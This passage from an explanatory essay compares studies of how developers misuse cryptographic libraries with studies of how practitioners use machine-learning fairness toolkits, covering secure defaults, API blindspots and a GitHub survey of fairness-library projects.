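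Copied code also fails for different reasons in security and fairness work. Code that accepts every certificate is unsafe in almost any app, so replacing the example developers copy with a secure one fixes the problem. A fairness toolkit's example can be correct for its own dataset and wrong for another, as with the favourable outcome in the tutoring task. Better examples would therefore help less with fairness than with encryption.

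Having many options causes trouble in both fields, but users in each respond differently. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an outdated encryption algorithm, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers as their source. The practitioners who wanted every fairness metric avoided choosing. The library experiment also gives evidence that removing options can help. A similar fairness experiment would give one group a full toolkit and another a short list of metrics, then check whose analysis suited the problem better.

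The evidence on popularity is weakest because neither field has tested whether trusting a tool for its popularity leads to mistakes. Participants who used PyCrypto had poor security results, but the researchers assigned it to them, so the experiment does not show that anyone trusted it for its popularity. Data scientists told Kaur and colleagues that they trusted tools partly because they were popular, but the study did not test whether those data scientists made more mistakes than others.

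### Why fairness has no safe default

A cryptographic library with secure defaults can protect even developers who have never heard of encryption modes. Egele and colleagues recommended replacing ECB as the default with a more secure mode, which would leave hardly any app worse off. Acar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of web frameworks by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt that also supports secure defaults. In that comparison, protections that the framework applied automatically improved security, while programmers readily forgot the ones they had to add themselves.

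A fairness toolkit cannot choose a metric in the same way, because the right metric depends on the decision being made. According to *AI Fairness 360*, fairness depends on context and "defies simple definition". In the job-interview example, whether the toolkit flagged the model or passed it would depend on the default metric.

Automatic correction would be even riskier. Equalizing selection rates can mean that some qualified people don't get an interview, whereas better encryption for one user doesn't make another user's data less safe.

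Developers' questions show the same difference. Nadi and colleagues, whose work Acar and colleagues summarize, studied 100 popular Stack Overflow posts about Java cryptography. Most of the problems came from the library's complexity rather than from a lack of knowledge about cryptography. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments about fairness libraries. Developers asked about bugs and installation, but they also struggled to understand what fairness meant in a given context. A better interface could solve most of the Java developers' problems, but a lender using a fairness library would still have to decide what counts as fair.

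Defaults can still prevent choices that are wrong in every context. For example, a SHAP plot could label its axis "log-odds" when it uses that scale, so users don't have to guess the unit. But the label would not help them judge a strange pattern, such as the spike at age 38.

The closest security counterpart to reading such a plot may be the work on API blindspots, features of a library that developers tend to misunderstand. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues describe a controlled experiment with 109 developers and 24 Java functions, and a replication with 129 others and 22 Python functions. They found that blindspots made developers significantly worse at reasoning about the code. Mistaking a SHAP value for a prediction is a similar error, since the user misunderstands what the software does. A library's developers can rename or rewrite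 a confusing function, but they can't fix a misleading pattern that comes from the user's own data.

Security questions do not always have right and wrong answers either. Half of the 28 apps examined by hand broke rules but were not found vulnerable, and some of the weaknesses in the others required an attacker to gain extra privileges first. Whether to fix such a weakness depends on who might attack and what they could gain. But developers who disagree about that can usually still agree that random keys are better than fixed ones, whereas people who disagree about whether a loan model should equalize approval rates or error rates may have no similar point of agreement.

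### What public code shows about fairness toolkits

Of the fairness studies, the one by Das and colleagues is closest to the scans of Android apps. They searched GitHub for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. They found 1,885 candidates, but only 204 remained after they removed false matches. The false matches were projects that mentioned a library only in a comment, imported it but never used it, or used unrelated software with a similar name.

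About 71% of the 204 projects were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials. The other 60 applied a library to practical problems, including credit approval and hospital stays.

| Measures used in the 60 practical projects | Projects |
|---|---|
| Supporting measures, such as counts of false positives | 50 |
| Ready-made metrics that compare groups | 10 |
| Metrics for individuals or for subgroups, such as women of a particular ethnicity | 0 |

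The first row suggests that few projects directly used the many fairness metrics available. The 50 projects in that row could still have examined differences between groups, because a developer can calculate false positives separately for women and men. Developers may have sensibly preferred simple measures or had difficulty with the ready-made ones, but the code alone doesn't show which.

It is easier to count how often projects use a toolkit than to judge how well they use it. Egele and colleagues' program could report that an app had broken a rule, but Das and colleagues' program could report only that a project had called a function. One project in Das and colleagues' sample used a fairness library's function that only converted a file of comments into another format and had no effect on fairness.

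 It only converted a file of comments into another format.

To illustrate how developers use AI Fairness 360, Das and colleagues print part of the code from a project that examined bias in the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police. One line subtracts 0.5 from the disparate-impact ratio and takes the absolute value. Equal rates give a ratio of 1, but the line returns zero when one group's rate is half the other's. Anyone who read the result as a distance from equality would then wrongly conclude that the rates were equal.

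The code also sets 1 as the favourable value of a label for weapon possession. If 1 means yes, as it usually does, the code treats a record of having a weapon as the good outcome. A program could find the first problem in thousands of projects by searching for the subtraction, but someone has to know what the label means to find the second.

*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* describes an evaluation by Biswas and colleagues that directly tested about 40 models from Kaggle, a site for sharing data and machine-learning code. Measuring the models' outputs reveals more than counting function calls, but unlike a fixed encryption key, a gap between groups is not in itself a mistake. The Kaggle models may also never have been used to make decisions about anyone.

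The evidence differs partly because anyone can download an Android app and inspect the code that its users run, while a lender's model normally stays on the lender's computers. Das and colleagues could see only public projects, and they excluded practical projects with a single contributor. Their sample is therefore weak evidence of how banks or hospitals use the toolkits.

Security researchers can also compare successive versions of an app. *Tracing Cryptographic Agility in Android and iOS Apps* describes work by Gao and colleagues, who expected developers to correct cryptographic mistakes over time. Instead, updates seemed to fix mistakes by accident, and later updates brought them back. Das and colleagues also followed projects from year to year, but they tracked which metrics and algorithms developers used, not whether errors disappeared.

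Security researchers have repeatedly assigned developers to different libraries, instructions or sources of help and then scored the code they wrote, but such experiments are still rare with machine-learning practitioners. None of the studies compared here gave the same people both a security task and a fairness task, so differences between the fields may partly reflect who took part and how much time they had.
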